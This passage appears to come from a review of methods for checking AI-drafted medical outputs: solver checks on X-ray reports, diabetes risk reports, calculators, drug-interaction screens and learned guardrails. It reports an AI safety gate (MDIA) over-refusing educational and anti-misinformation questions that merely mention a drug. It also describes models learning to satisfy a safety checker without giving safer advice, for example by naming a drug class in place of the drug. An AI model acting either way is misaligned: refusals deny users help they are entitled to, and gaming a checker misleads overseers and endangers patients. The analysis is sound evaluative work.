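Z3 never receives the image, so the check passes a false diagnosis if the model also writes a false finding that supports it. Suppose the X-ray is normal, but the model writes "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" in the Findings and "small left pleural effusion" in the Impression. The translation is accurate and the rule applies, so the verdict is "supported". If the model had made up only the effusion, the filter would have deleted it.

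Models often report effusions that aren't there. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compared model-drafted reports for 478 emergency patients in Seoul with same-day CT scans. MedGemma reported an effusion in 145 of the 202 patients who had one and in 69 of the 276 who didn't, so about a third of its reported effusions were false. Lingshu reported an effusion in only 43 of the 202. A solver can't recover the other 159 unless the draft at least describes a sign of the fluid.

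In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) counted 44,888 errors in the output of six models shown chest X-rays. Half were invented findings, 30% were omissions, 6.5% were reasoning errors and 0.3% were self-contradictions. A solver could catch errors of the last two kinds and some of the inventions, namely diagnoses with no finding to support them. But it cannot detect that the model invented or overlooked a finding in the image. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

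Catching these errors requires evidence from outside the draft. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker called RAD-LINTER, which uses an image classifier to score nine abnormalities and a small language model to compare the scores with the report. If the score for effusion is high but the report contains "no effusion", RAD-LINTER flags the disagreement for a clinician.

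Cheng and colleagues' test pairs each report with two sets of scores, one that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so a checker that ignores either the report or the scores can't do better than 50%. RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that looks for keywords and nearby words such as "no" or "possible". These figures measure agreement with the classifier's scores, and the classifier can be wrong about the patient. RAD-LINTER would complement the solver, because it compares the report with evidence from the image, while the solver compares the Impression with the Findings.

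The keyword program's weaker result also suggests a possible problem with the second step of the solver check, which finds diagnoses in the Impression by matching strings. A crude matcher would count "no pleural effusion" as a diagnosis of effusion. The paper does not describe how its matcher handles negation.

### Correct diagnoses that the rules delete

The filter can also delete a correct diagnosis. *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura* (Ilsen, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 200 mL of fluid usually blunts the angle, but sometimes 500 mL or more collects without doing so. In a patient lying down, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and appears as a faint haze. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* reports that up to a litre can leave the angle sharp. Many intensive care patients are X-rayed lying down. If a model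 correctly describes haze over the lower left chest and diagnoses an effusion, a rule base that recognises only blunted angles will delete the diagnosis.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. Ilsen and colleagues point out that thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, can also obliterate the angle. If a model correctly describes a blunted angle and attributes it to old scarring, the solver will report a missed effusion. The builders could add a rule for haze and an exception for thickening, and clinicians may have added both to the real rule base. But this kind of logic can't express the true claim that a blunted angle usually means effusion, only the false claim that it always does. A risk model could attach a probability to the sign instead.

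Omissions in the draft cause a different problem, because the translation step follows the closed-world assumption and treats anything the text doesn't affirm as false. A draft that never mentions the angles, one that describes them as sharp, and one that reports "possible blunting" all get the same value. Singh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that reports customarily leave out normal findings. *CLEAR* (2025), which had radiologists review labels for X-ray reports, supports them to some extent, noting that radiologists often don't state negative findings.

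The assumption doesn't affect the one-rule example. That rule supports an effusion only if the angle is blunted, and an unmentioned angle doesn't meet that condition whether it counts as false or unknown. However, the assumption can cause errors in rules that contain "not". For example, CheXpert has a "No Finding" label for images without any abnormality, and a natural rule for it would require every abnormality on the list to be absent. A draft whose Findings section described only a normal heart would then entail a normal chest, because the lungs would count as clear even though the draft never mentioned them. VerClin's "unknown" value would prevent this.

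*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) contains a real example of such a reversal. Two automated judges checked whether an X-ray record supported a sentence denying pleural effusion. Both rejected the sentence when the record didn't mention effusion and accepted it when the record listed effusion as absent.

The solver check in Lim and colleagues' study assumes, for both the MedGemma and Lingshu models, that a finding the report doesn't mention is absent. This assumption is more reliable for MedGemma, whose reports had a median of 275 words, than for Lingshu, whose median was only 32. When a long list of normal findings doesn't mention an effusion, that is fairly good evidence that the model saw none. A 32-word report may just not have covered effusions.

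### What the guarantee covers

Singh and colleagues guarantee that every diagnosis that passes is correct if the model has described the image correctly, the translation is faithful and the rules are right. Z3's check is as reliable as any proof and takes only milliseconds. But they also write that the filter "provably eliminates unsupported hallucinations", which readers could easily take to mean that the remaining diagnoses are true of the patient. According to CheXpert's labels, about 70% of the MedGemma-27B diagnoses that remained after filtering were wrong.

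The evidence for the translation step is a manual check of 100 translations by experts in formal verification, who found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a hospital that processed 1,000 drafts a day would mistranslate about 30 of them. The experts were trained in logic, so a radiologist might have objected to a translation that they accepted.

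Amazon's checker handles this risk by having three language models translate each text and using a solver to test whether the translations agree. In An and colleagues' experiments on questions about written policies, requiring all three to agree raised soundness from 98.4% to 99.4% but lowered recall from 28.0% to 14.9%. Recall might fall less for X-ray reports, because the list of findings is short and fixed. Singh and colleagues propose instead measuring how uncertain the translation is and showing this to the radiologist.

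They leave the accuracy of the findings to the radiologist, who is supposed to confirm them before relying on the solver. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it gives the radiologist the part of the job in which Wang and Li found most of the errors. It also saves less work than it seems, since a radiologist who has just confirmed that an angle is blunted will usually think of an effusion without help.

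The solver might be more useful if it annotated diagnoses instead of deleting them. Next to an effusion diagnosis, it could show the note "no blunted angle described" and let the radiologist look at the image again. It could also list missed diagnoses. The seven models left out between 29% and 80% of the diagnoses that the rules entailed given the models' own findings. The filtering experiment only removed diagnoses, so it provides no evidence on how many of those omissions were real diseases.

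## Checking a diabetes report against the record, the risk score and the guideline

In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that they built with Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. It runs entirely on the hospital's own computers and estimates each patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. When a clinician selects a patient, the system drafts a report and, unlike the X-ray solver, checks the draft against outside material: laboratory results, a risk score and passages from a guideline.

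### How the report comes together

DIASENTINEL uses two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. Shueh and colleagues trained one version further on hospital records, and it estimates the risk. The other writes the report and later checks whether the guideline supports the report's recommendations. Ordinary programs fetch the records, find the risk factors, calculate the trends and search the guideline.

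The paper's sample patient is a man with a body mass index (BMI) of 28.3, a fasting glucose of 112, a blood pressure of 140/85 and an LDL cholesterol of 162. His HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, is 6.1%. The program checks records like his for risk factors with six threshold rules. Five cover HbA1c, fasting glucose, BMI, blood pressure and LDL cholesterol, and the sixth covers high triglycerides combined with low HDL cholesterol. When a rule applies, the program stores the value, a severity level and a short reason, such as that an HbA1c of 6.1% is in the prediabetes range. The man's report lists prediabetes, abnormal fasting glucose and overweight among his risk factors, with the most urgent first.

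The trend rules compare the earliest and latest values of each measurement over the past 365 days. If the difference is within a tolerance band for that measurement, the trend is "stable". Otherwise it is "rising" or "improving". If there are too few results, the label is "insufficient data". The program also records whether the value has crossed a clinically important threshold and writes a short summary that the language model is instructed to copy word for word. Because the rules use only the first and last values, a fasting glucose of 100 in January, 124 in June and 101 in December would probably count as stable.

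For the recommendations, a search program looks through 382 passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2026 guideline. The language model then writes the report and attaches a source, section and page to each recommendation that relies on a passage. In a test with 49 answerable questions, the search program's top five results included, on average, about three-quarters of the passages that annotators marked as relevant.

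### Five checks and an altered report

Before the clinician sees the report, DIASENTINEL runs five checks on it.

| Part of the report | What the check compares it with | Who or what compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score and tier (high, medium or low) | The stored output of the risk model | Fixed rules |
| Numerical values | The values in the patient's record | Fixed rules |
| Trends | The labels from the trend rules | Fixed rules |
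| Citations | The passages that the search returned | Fixed rules |
| Recommendations | The text of the guideline passages | Language model |

To demonstrate the trend check, Shueh and colleagues altered another patient's report to say that fasting glucose was rising, although the trend rules had labelled it stable. The results panel showed 11 of 12 items as passed and flagged the trend. It displayed the expected label beside the altered one, with buttons for the doctor to accept or override the finding.

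The laboratory results come straight from the hospital's database, so no language model can misread them before the check. This avoids the kind of mistake that caused most of MedDEx's wrong cancer stages. But the trend check compares the report with the output of the system's own trend rules. If those rules label the glucose series above as stable, a report that copies the label passes, even though a doctor would want to know about the June value.

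The checks only annotate the report, and they keep a permanent log of their findings. Shueh and colleagues chose this design to leave the final judgement to clinicians, because they worry that people may rely too heavily on automated tools. For the same reason, DIASENTINEL doesn't recommend specific drugs or doses. Annotating also avoids deleting correct statements, as the X-ray filter did with some diagnoses. But the false statement about rising glucose stays in the report, and the panel that corrects it is further down the page. The panel opens automatically when a check flags something, but doctors who routinely override drug alerts may ignore it too.

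### What planted errors can show

Shueh and colleagues tested each of the four rule-based checks on three cases with a planted error and three without. The checks caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean cases. The test was so small that, even if the cases were a random sample, the results would be compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74% for the four checks combined and 29% for any single check (the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals).

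The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, and even a low rate matters because each report goes through several comparisons. If each of 12 items had a 2% false-alarm rate and the mistakes were independent, about one sound report in five would have at least one false flag.

Shueh and colleagues tested the language model that judges the recommendations on a larger set of claims, 20 that a guideline passage supported and 20 that it didn't. The model flagged 16 of the 20 unsupported claims and none of the supported ones. They ran the test three times with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero, and got the same 40 verdicts each time. One of the four missed claims passed because it contained numbers that also appeared in the passage. For the other three, the model returned "uncertain", which the program converts to a pass. Since the check never blocks anything, the program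 could show "uncertain" to the doctor instead. The doctor would then have been alerted to 19 of the 20 unsupported claims, though perhaps also to some of the supported ones.

Planting errors in reports is a good way to test whether a check works as intended, but it can't show which errors a language model makes on its own, or how often. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score for detecting false statements reflects both the detector and the test set, and that how a test set is made determines which errors it contains. Shueh and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't establish how reliable the checks would be in clinical use.

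Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, tested how well coded rules catch planted and natural confusions between left and right in X-ray reports. They planted errors by swapping one "left" or "right" in each of 889 correct reports, and a radiologist found 120 natural errors in 10,000 real reports. The rules caught 88% of the planted errors but only 10 of 18 natural ones (56%) at a hospital branch whose reports hadn't been used to write the rules. Even in the real reports that the radiologist had used to refine the rules, they caught only 68% of the natural errors. Natural errors were more common in reports that covered several examinations, and Weng and colleagues point out that random swaps don't imitate mistakes such as copying old text without changing the side.

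When GPT-4o standardised the wording before the rules ran, the check caught 16 of the 18 natural errors (89%), close to the 92.5% it caught among planted ones. But the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 99.6% on the planted set to 69.6% on the real reports, because half the reports in the planted set contained an error, compared with 1% of the real ones. The published figures imply that the false-alarm rate hardly changed and was below 0.5% in both sets.

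Performance on planted errors sometimes carries over better to natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on false statements planted in scientific peer reviews. It found all 20 natural false statements in a set of 1,161 reviews, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms.

Natural errors may also include kinds that nobody planted. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* counted 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, and omissions were the most common type. The planted errors that Shueh and colleagues describe are all false statements, such as altered values and wrong citations. A report that left out the sample patient's LDL cholesterol of 162 might pass all five checks. To find out which errors occur naturally, clinicians would have to read a few hundred unaltered reports and mark everything wrong or missing.

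### Agreement with a mediocre risk score

A report passes the risk check if its score and tier match the risk model's stored output, whether or not that output is accurate. The usual measure of a risk model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DIASENTINEL's model reached 0.737, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.694 to 0.773.

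On the same patients, XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.731, and logistic regression, a much simpler formula, reached 0.697. The confidence intervals overlap. XGBoost did better on a measure that depends on how many of the highest-scoring patients develop diabetes (an AUPRC of 0.211 against 0.146). The language model therefore had no clear advantage over a program that needs far less computing power. It also lacked age, a known risk factor for type 2 diabetes, because the available data didn't include it. *Risk stratification at prediabetes onset and association with diabetes outcomes* describes another one-year score that reached 0.816, but that study included only people with newly recorded prediabetes, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

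The model's raw estimates averaged 21.3%, although only 6.0% of patients developed diabetes within the year. Shueh and colleagues made the probabilities realistic on average with a correction called Platt scaling, which lowers every estimate by a fixed formula, so that a raw 50% becomes about 17%. The correction leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it can't improve the AUROC. The table shows the corrected results for 4,982 patients whose records were not used in training. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

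| Tier | Patients | Average predicted risk | Share who developed diabetes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5.6% or more) | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% | 189 |
| Medium (3.5% to 5.6%) | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 62 |
| Low (below 3.5%) | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 48 |

The predictions are accurate for each tier as a whole. But about 48 of the 300 or so patients who developed diabetes were in the low tier, and a report calling any of them low-risk would have passed the check. A low estimate isn't wrong just because an unlikely event happened, but a model that ranked patients better would have put fewer of them in the low tier. In the high tier, 88% of patients did not develop diabetes within the year.

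A second risk model would be a more informative check. If XGBoost put a patient in the high tier and the language model put the same patient in the low tier, the doctor would learn that the score was doubtful. Comparing the report with its own score cannot show this. Shueh and colleagues did not test a check of this kind.

### Giving the model a calculator

Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, divided the work differently, using a language model to read the case and a validated calculator to work out the score. In *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math*, they describe a test on 48 medical calculations, ranging from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Websites such as MDCalc are designed for a person to fill in a form, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that a language model can use directly.

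According to the 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research*, the calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based systems and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. They also worked better than retrieved text or a tool for running code. Newer models need less help. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found that one mid-range model's accuracy on 1,100 calculations rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when its instructions included the formula. He estimates that GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, would reach about 95% to 97%.

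A calculator can still receive the wrong inputs or contain a mistake. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write the code for 55 calculators and a small model, Qwen3-8B, extract the inputs. On a corrected version of the same benchmark, this arrangement got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 69.5% when the small model answered directly after similar training. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one wrong input. The other 66 had the right inputs but calculator errors, including rounding and formatting mistakes.

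One of the input errors concerned the HEART score of a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure. The benchmark's answer included high cholesterol as a third risk factor because he was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model left it out, so the calculator returned 4 instead of 5. Both scores put him in the moderate-risk group. The benchmark's answer is debatable, because doctors often prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal.

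A calculator error in the same study could have done more harm. The calculator had to convert a hydrocortisone dose into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. GPT-5.5's code searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the code treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Zhong and colleagues had tried each calculator on eight examples and let GPT-5.5 repair it, but this mistake remained. A deterministic program with such a fault gives the same wrong answer every time the case comes up. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's original calculators, including a misspelling of "liver disease" that removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it.

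The model may also choose the wrong calculator. Most benchmarks name the calculator to use, but a doctor is more likely to ask how worried to be about a patient's chest pain. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedMCP-Calc*, wrote 118 tasks with vague requests like this, most of which need several calculators and a search through a database of patient records. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 23 models they tested, chose 67% of the required calculators and found 71% of the required inputs, but only 34% of its results were correct. That model dates from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

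Faulty inputs can also go unnoticed for years in systems that don't use a language model. QRISK2 is a formula that British general practitioners used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In 2016 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced that the version in a widely used record system, SystmOne, had given some patients scores that were too high or too low. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* explains that the software omitted some clinical codes and mistranslated others between two coding schemes. Only a handful of patients crossed a treatment threshold as a result. According to an official account published by Pulse, the errors could have affected scores since 2009, either when the software filled in the form from the patient's record or when a practice ran reports that used the scores to identify patients. Doctors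 who cleared the form and typed in the data themselves got the right score, so regularly comparing the two methods on a few patients could have exposed the fault much earlier.

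## Screening drafted prescriptions for interactions and contraindications

Shueh and colleagues kept specific drugs and doses out of DIASENTINEL's reports. When a draft does name drugs, the most common check is a lookup. A program finds each drug from the draft in a standard list, then searches a database for contraindications and for interactions with the patient's other drugs. Hospital alerts check orders that people write in much the same way. The lookup is simple, but it is harder to decide what a system should do when it finds a match and to determine how much safer the drafts become.

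### One prescription, step by step

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots. He takes warfarin, which slows clotting, along with metoprolol and 325 mg of aspirin a day. He is allergic to shellfish, and his kidney function is mildly reduced. The prescription to check is warfarin, 5 mg once daily. Suppose a language model drafted it under the brand name Coumadin, and the man's notes abbreviate aspirin to "ASA".

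1. **Extraction.** The program finds "Coumadin" in the draft and "warfarin", "metoprolol" and "ASA" in the notes.
2. **Names.** It looks up each name in RxNorm, a drug vocabulary that assigns every drug an identifier. Coumadin and warfarin lead to the same ingredient, so the program can tell that the draft continues a drug the man already takes. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm API* also accepts product codes, which helps when a record lists packages instead of names.
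3. **Pairs.** The program pairs the drafted drug with each of the others, giving warfarin with aspirin and warfarin with metoprolol.
4. **Interactions.** It searches for each pair in a database such as DrugBank or DDInter, which grades interactions as major, moderate or minor. Warfarin and aspirin both make bleeding more likely, so this pair produces a match.
5. **Contraindications.** It compares warfarin with the man's diagnoses, allergies and test results. The shellfish allergy and the mild kidney impairment don't rule the drug out.
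6. **Verdict.** A rule determines whether the match blocks the draft, sends it back or adds a note.

Khosravi and colleagues label this prescription unsafe because of the interaction and the risk of bleeding. Cardiologists sometimes combine the two drugs on purpose, for instance in some patients with artificial heart valves, so a note to the doctor may be better than an automatic deletion.

The number of drug pairs to check grows quickly with the number of drugs. A draft that adds *k* drugs to the *n* a patient already takes creates *kn* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 new pairs. Adding one drug for a patient on 12 others requires 12 lookups, but reviewing all 13 drugs together requires 78. If 2% of pairs triggered an irrelevant warning, and the warnings were independent, about four in five reviews of 13 drugs would include at least one. This is one reason hospitals set a minimum severity for interaction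 alerts.

Most of the other mistakes come from the first two steps. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, point out that "ASA" can mean either aspirin or the American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of patients. If the program reads it as the grading, it leaves aspirin off the list and the prescription passes. A program that overlooks the negation in "the patient denies use of metformin" adds a drug that the patient doesn't take.

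RxNorm supplies drug names but not interactions. The National Library of Medicine discontinued the interaction features of its drug browser, RxNav, on 2 January 2024, and the drug services it now lists cover names and classes. Anyone building an interaction check has to get the interaction data from another source and keep it up to date.

### CLIN-LLM and the missing count

*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) screens treatments after a language model has drafted them. A classifier first assigns the patient's symptoms and vital signs to one of 24 diseases. It does this several times with random parts of the network switched off, and if the answers vary too much, as they did in 18% of cases, the system refers the case to an expert instead of drafting a treatment. For the remaining cases, it retrieves similar conversations between doctors and patients, and a small language model,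 FLAN-T5, drafts a treatment. The system then checks the draft against antibiotic rules and for unsafe drug combinations, and revises or flags it if it fails either check.

Hasan and colleagues report that their system made 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than GPT-5. They don't define "unsafe" or give the number of cases or the number of unsafe suggestions from either system. The reduction could be from three to one or from 300 to 100, and only the second would be good evidence. The abstract names GPT-5 as the comparison model, but the conclusion names GPT-3.5 and Med-PaLM. GPT-5's F1 score for diagnosis is also inconsistent, at 87.5% in one table and 93.3% in another.

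Even if the 67% is accurate, it can't be attributed to the filter, because Hasan and colleagues never ran CLIN-LLM with the filter switched off. The two systems also use different language models, and only CLIN-LLM retrieves earlier conversations and refers uncertain cases. Referring 18% of cases would remove 18% of the unsafe suggestions before any rule ran if those suggestions were spread evenly across cases, and more if they were concentrated in the uncertain ones. MEDIC, Amazon's pharmacy system, did better than T5 because it withheld suggestions in this way. Hasan and colleagues don't say how they counted the referred cases.

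The interaction check is also hard to assess. Hasan and colleagues attribute it to RxNorm and don't name a separate source of interaction data, although the National Library of Medicine had closed its interaction service the year before.

One of their sample cases shows how an antibiotic rule could miss a treatment that suits the diagnosis but is wrong for the patient. A patient reports only trouble breathing and pressure in the chest. CLIN-LLM diagnoses pneumonia and recommends antibiotics, and the reviewing clinicians approve. But these symptoms could also mean a heart attack, which the classifier could not have suggested because it is not among the 24 diseases.

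A better experiment would run the filter on every draft in one set. Infectious disease specialists, without knowing which version they were reading, would count the unsafe suggestions before and after filtering, and the good suggestions that the filter had changed.

### MDIA and over-refusal

MDIA, the system that Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested on HealthBench Professional, has a check that compares the drugs in a request with the patient's condition and can stop the system from writing a document. Its short table of contraindications includes isotretinoin (an acne drug) in pregnancy, beta-blockers in badly worsening asthma, the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in people with weakened immune systems, and loperamide (a diarrhoea drug) in patients with a fever. If someone asks MDIA to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C, it should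 either refuse or add a warning in the patient's language.

The gate consists of about 150 lines of instructions that resemble a rule base. A language model applies them, not a rule engine, so the same request could get different verdicts on different days.

At first, the gate covered only writing tasks. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco extended it to every task, MDIA's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. The model had started to refuse educational questions and requests for help in countering misinformation just because they mentioned a drug. This over-refusal is a false alarm by a check that can block an answer. Cruz and Rey-Blanco then limited the gate to documents that tell someone what to take or do, such as translated prescriptions and discharge leaflets. They also explicitly exempted discussions, giving the example of talking points for a conversation with a colleague who thinks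 vaccines cause autism.

The limited gate raised the score by 2.2 points on all 525 cases and by 5 points on the adversarial ones. The 2.2-point gain is no larger than the standard error on the full set, so it could be due to chance. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn that results on 50 cases are noisy, with a standard error of about 7 points. Another change that seemed to gain 3.4 points on 50 cases lost 2.5 on the full set. The wider gate's 13.8-point fall is probably real, since its refusals explain it, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Neither figure includes a count of dangerous documents, so the experiment can't show how many the wider gate's refusals would have stopped.

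A check can avoid much of this over-refusal by extracting the proposed action as well as the drug's name. The metformin rule needed both "metformin" and "start", so it would not apply to a paragraph explaining why metformin is risky in kidney disease. More general safety filters have a similar problem with over-refusal. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on high-risk medical questions and found that they prevented some harmful answers but blocked crudely and offered little safe help.

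### Training a model to satisfy the constraints

Abdullah and colleagues apply medical constraints while training the language model. The model, which has seven billion parameters, generates eight answers to each of 1,750 questions. A neural network trained on a knowledge graph of 847,392 medical items scores the answers for safety, and the researchers train the language model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. After five rounds, they remove the scoring network, so nothing checks the answers that users receive.

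In simplified notation, the score is *s* = *h* × *g* × (1 − *i*), where *h*, *g* and *i* each run from 0 to 1. The value *h* measures whether the answer keeps the body within safe limits, such as a normal potassium level. The value *g* measures how plausible the links between the answer's drugs and conditions are, and *i* is the severity of its worst drug interaction. An answer counts as safe if *s* is above 0.85. Multiplying prevents good features from making up for a dangerous one. If *i* is 0.9, *s* can't exceed 0.1, whereas an average of the three terms could reach 0.7.

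For comparison, Abdullah and colleagues built an output check from DrugBank. It looks for listed contraindications and breaches of fixed physiological limits, and if it finds any, it makes the model try again, up to three times. A variant also tells the model what was wrong. The team used the same checker to judge every system's answers to 500 invented test cases, and physicians read 100 answers from each of six systems.

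| System | Safe according to the graph model | Safe according to the DrugBank checker | Answers with physiologically impossible statements, according to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model, no check | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| Model trained on human preferences | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| DrugBank check with retries | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| DrugBank check with retries and feedback | 79.4% | 83.7% | not assessed |
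| Model trained with the graph model | **90.8%** | **86.4%** | **5.1%** |

The graph model can't independently evaluate a system it helped train. If it gave a dangerous answer a high score, the language model would learn to write more answers like it, and the graph model would score those highly too. Measured safety would rise while patients became worse off. Abdullah and colleagues recognise this problem, so they added the DrugBank checker as a second check.

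The DrugBank checker wasn't used in that training, but the evaluation is also circular for the two systems that use the checker to correct their drafts. Even with this advantage, they scored only 82.4% and 83.7%. More than 16% of their answers still broke a rule after three retries, and the systems evidently released them anyway. If they had withheld those answers, they would have scored 100% on the rest but left many questions unanswered. The graph-trained model therefore beat a rule check that had no final veto, by at most 4 points.

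Abdullah and colleagues' system scored 4.4 points lower with the DrugBank checker than with the graph model. They attribute this to the DrugBank checker's narrower coverage, since the graph model can follow up to three links from a drug to a possible harm. But a checker with narrower coverage should find fewer violations, and the DrugBank checker found more. At least 22 of the 500 answers must have passed the graph model but broken a DrugBank rule. In those cases, either the rules were too strict or the graph model missed a danger, and clinicians would have to read the answers to find out which.

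The two judges also share some of their facts, since the knowledge graph draws partly on DrugBank, so both could miss an interaction that DrugBank lacks. Coverage of the most serious interactions matters a lot. When Abdullah and colleagues deleted the most severe tenth of the links, the share of safe answers fell by 4.7 percentage points, nearly as much as when they deleted a random fifth.

The physicians' verdicts are the best evidence because they depend on neither program. The graph-trained model did better by this measure, but with only 100 answers per system, the 95% confidence interval for its 5.1% runs from 2.2% to 11.3%. The DrugBank check's 9.8% falls within that range, so the difference may be due to chance.

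A model can also learn to satisfy a checker without giving safer advice. Abdullah and colleagues list several ways, including adding vague conditions and replacing a drug's name with its class. For example, if a draft for a patient on warfarin recommends "an anti-inflammatory" instead of ibuprofen, a lookup by drug name finds nothing, and the patient may still buy ibuprofen. A rule that sends back any prescription without a specific drug would catch this substitution.

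The obvious next step is to keep a rule check running after training. Abdullah and colleagues propose this for doubtful answers but haven't tested it. It would also make updates easier, because adding a newly discovered interaction to a lookup takes one database entry, whereas their current method requires retraining both models.

### Learned guardrails and real patients

A guardrail is a program that judges whether a request or an answer is safe. Khosravi and colleagues trained language models to act as guardrails for prescriptions, using a 20-field profile of each patient. Their benchmark has 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common drugs, with labels for 17 types of hazard. The drugs in the test set do not appear in the training set, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

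They also tested the models on real people's data from three American sources: FAERS (reports of side effects), NHANES (a national health survey) and MIMIC-IV (hospital records). Deterministic rules labelled a prescription unsafe if, for instance, DDInter listed a major interaction, the patient's kidney function was too poor for the drug, or the drug appeared in the Beers criteria, a list of drugs that older adults should generally avoid. A further test used pairs of drugs from DDInter, all with the same invented healthy patient.

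The table compares the model Qwen3-4B before and after training with a reward for naming the right hazards. The catch rates outside the first row are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Test cases | Catch rate, untrained | False-alarm rate, untrained | Catch rate, trained | False-alarm rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 75% | 10% | 96% | 13% |
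| FAERS | 81% | 38% | 97% | 75% |
| NHANES | 85% | 44% | 92% | 71% |
| MIMIC-IV | 90% | 59% | 99% | 90% |
| Drug pairs, healthy patient | 54% | 45% | 6% | 2% |

The trained model does very well on invented patients but is close to useless on hospital records, where it flags nearly every patient. If 5% of prescriptions in a hospital were unsafe, only about 5.4% of its alarms would be right, so a doctor would do almost as well by picking prescriptions at random. The other trained models did no better overall, with false-alarm rates between 81% and 98% on the three sources. Training did raise the share of unsafe patients for whom Qwen3-4B named the right hazard, from 6% or less to at least 84% in each source. But the model named about three hazards per unsafe patient, and only a third of them matched the labels.

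The trained model seems to respond more to how ill the patient looks than to the drugs. Of the 500 interacting drug pairs, 250 had a major interaction, but the model flagged only about 30 pairs in all. It therefore missed at least 220 major interactions that a lookup in DDInter finds every time. Khosravi and colleagues think the simpler invented profiles taught the models to treat any detail about a patient as a sign of risk.

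Some of the false alarms may be correct, because the rules label only ten of the 17 hazard types. They don't cover allergies, doses, heart problems, breathing problems, bleeding, infection or weight, which together make up 43% of the hazard labels in the invented cases. A patient with a penicillin allergy who was prescribed amoxicillin would count as safe unless another rule applied. Khosravi and colleagues therefore treat the false-alarm rates as upper limits. Still, unlabelled hazards could explain a rate of 90% only if almost every "safe" hospital patient had one.

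The lack of independent labels also prevents a fair comparison between the guardrails and a rule engine. An engine using the rules that produced the existing labels would agree with all of them, including the wrong ones, and score 100%. Clinicians would need to label the cases independently to show which approach protects patients better.

The trained Qwen3-4B is weak on allergies and doses, two of the most important hazards a learned guardrail would have to catch if a lookup handled only interactions. Even on invented patients, its F1 score was 0.53 for allergies and 0.56 for doses, compared with 0.84 for interactions. Coded rules can check both when the record contains the necessary facts, and the hospitals using Medi-Span caught most errors of both kinds.

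## A guideline knowledge graph for antibiotic choice in pneumonia

An interaction database can show that a proposed drug is dangerous for a patient with pneumonia, but not which antibiotic to give. Doctors often have to choose before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so they base the choice on the guideline, the severity of the illness, and how well the patient's liver and kidneys clear drugs. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making this choice. A language model receives facts from a knowledge graph of guideline text, the treatments of similar past patients, and rules written by clinicians, then recommends antibiotics and doses.

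### From guideline text to links

The team built the graph with LightRAG, an open-source program that Guo, Xia and colleagues describe in *LightRAG* (2024). The program cuts documents into chunks and has a language model list the entities in each chunk and the relations between them. For example, from a sentence about giving less levofloxacin to patients with poor kidney function, the model could extract the link "levofloxacin, dose adjustment for, kidney impairment". The model also writes a short description of each entity and relation, and the program merges duplicates.

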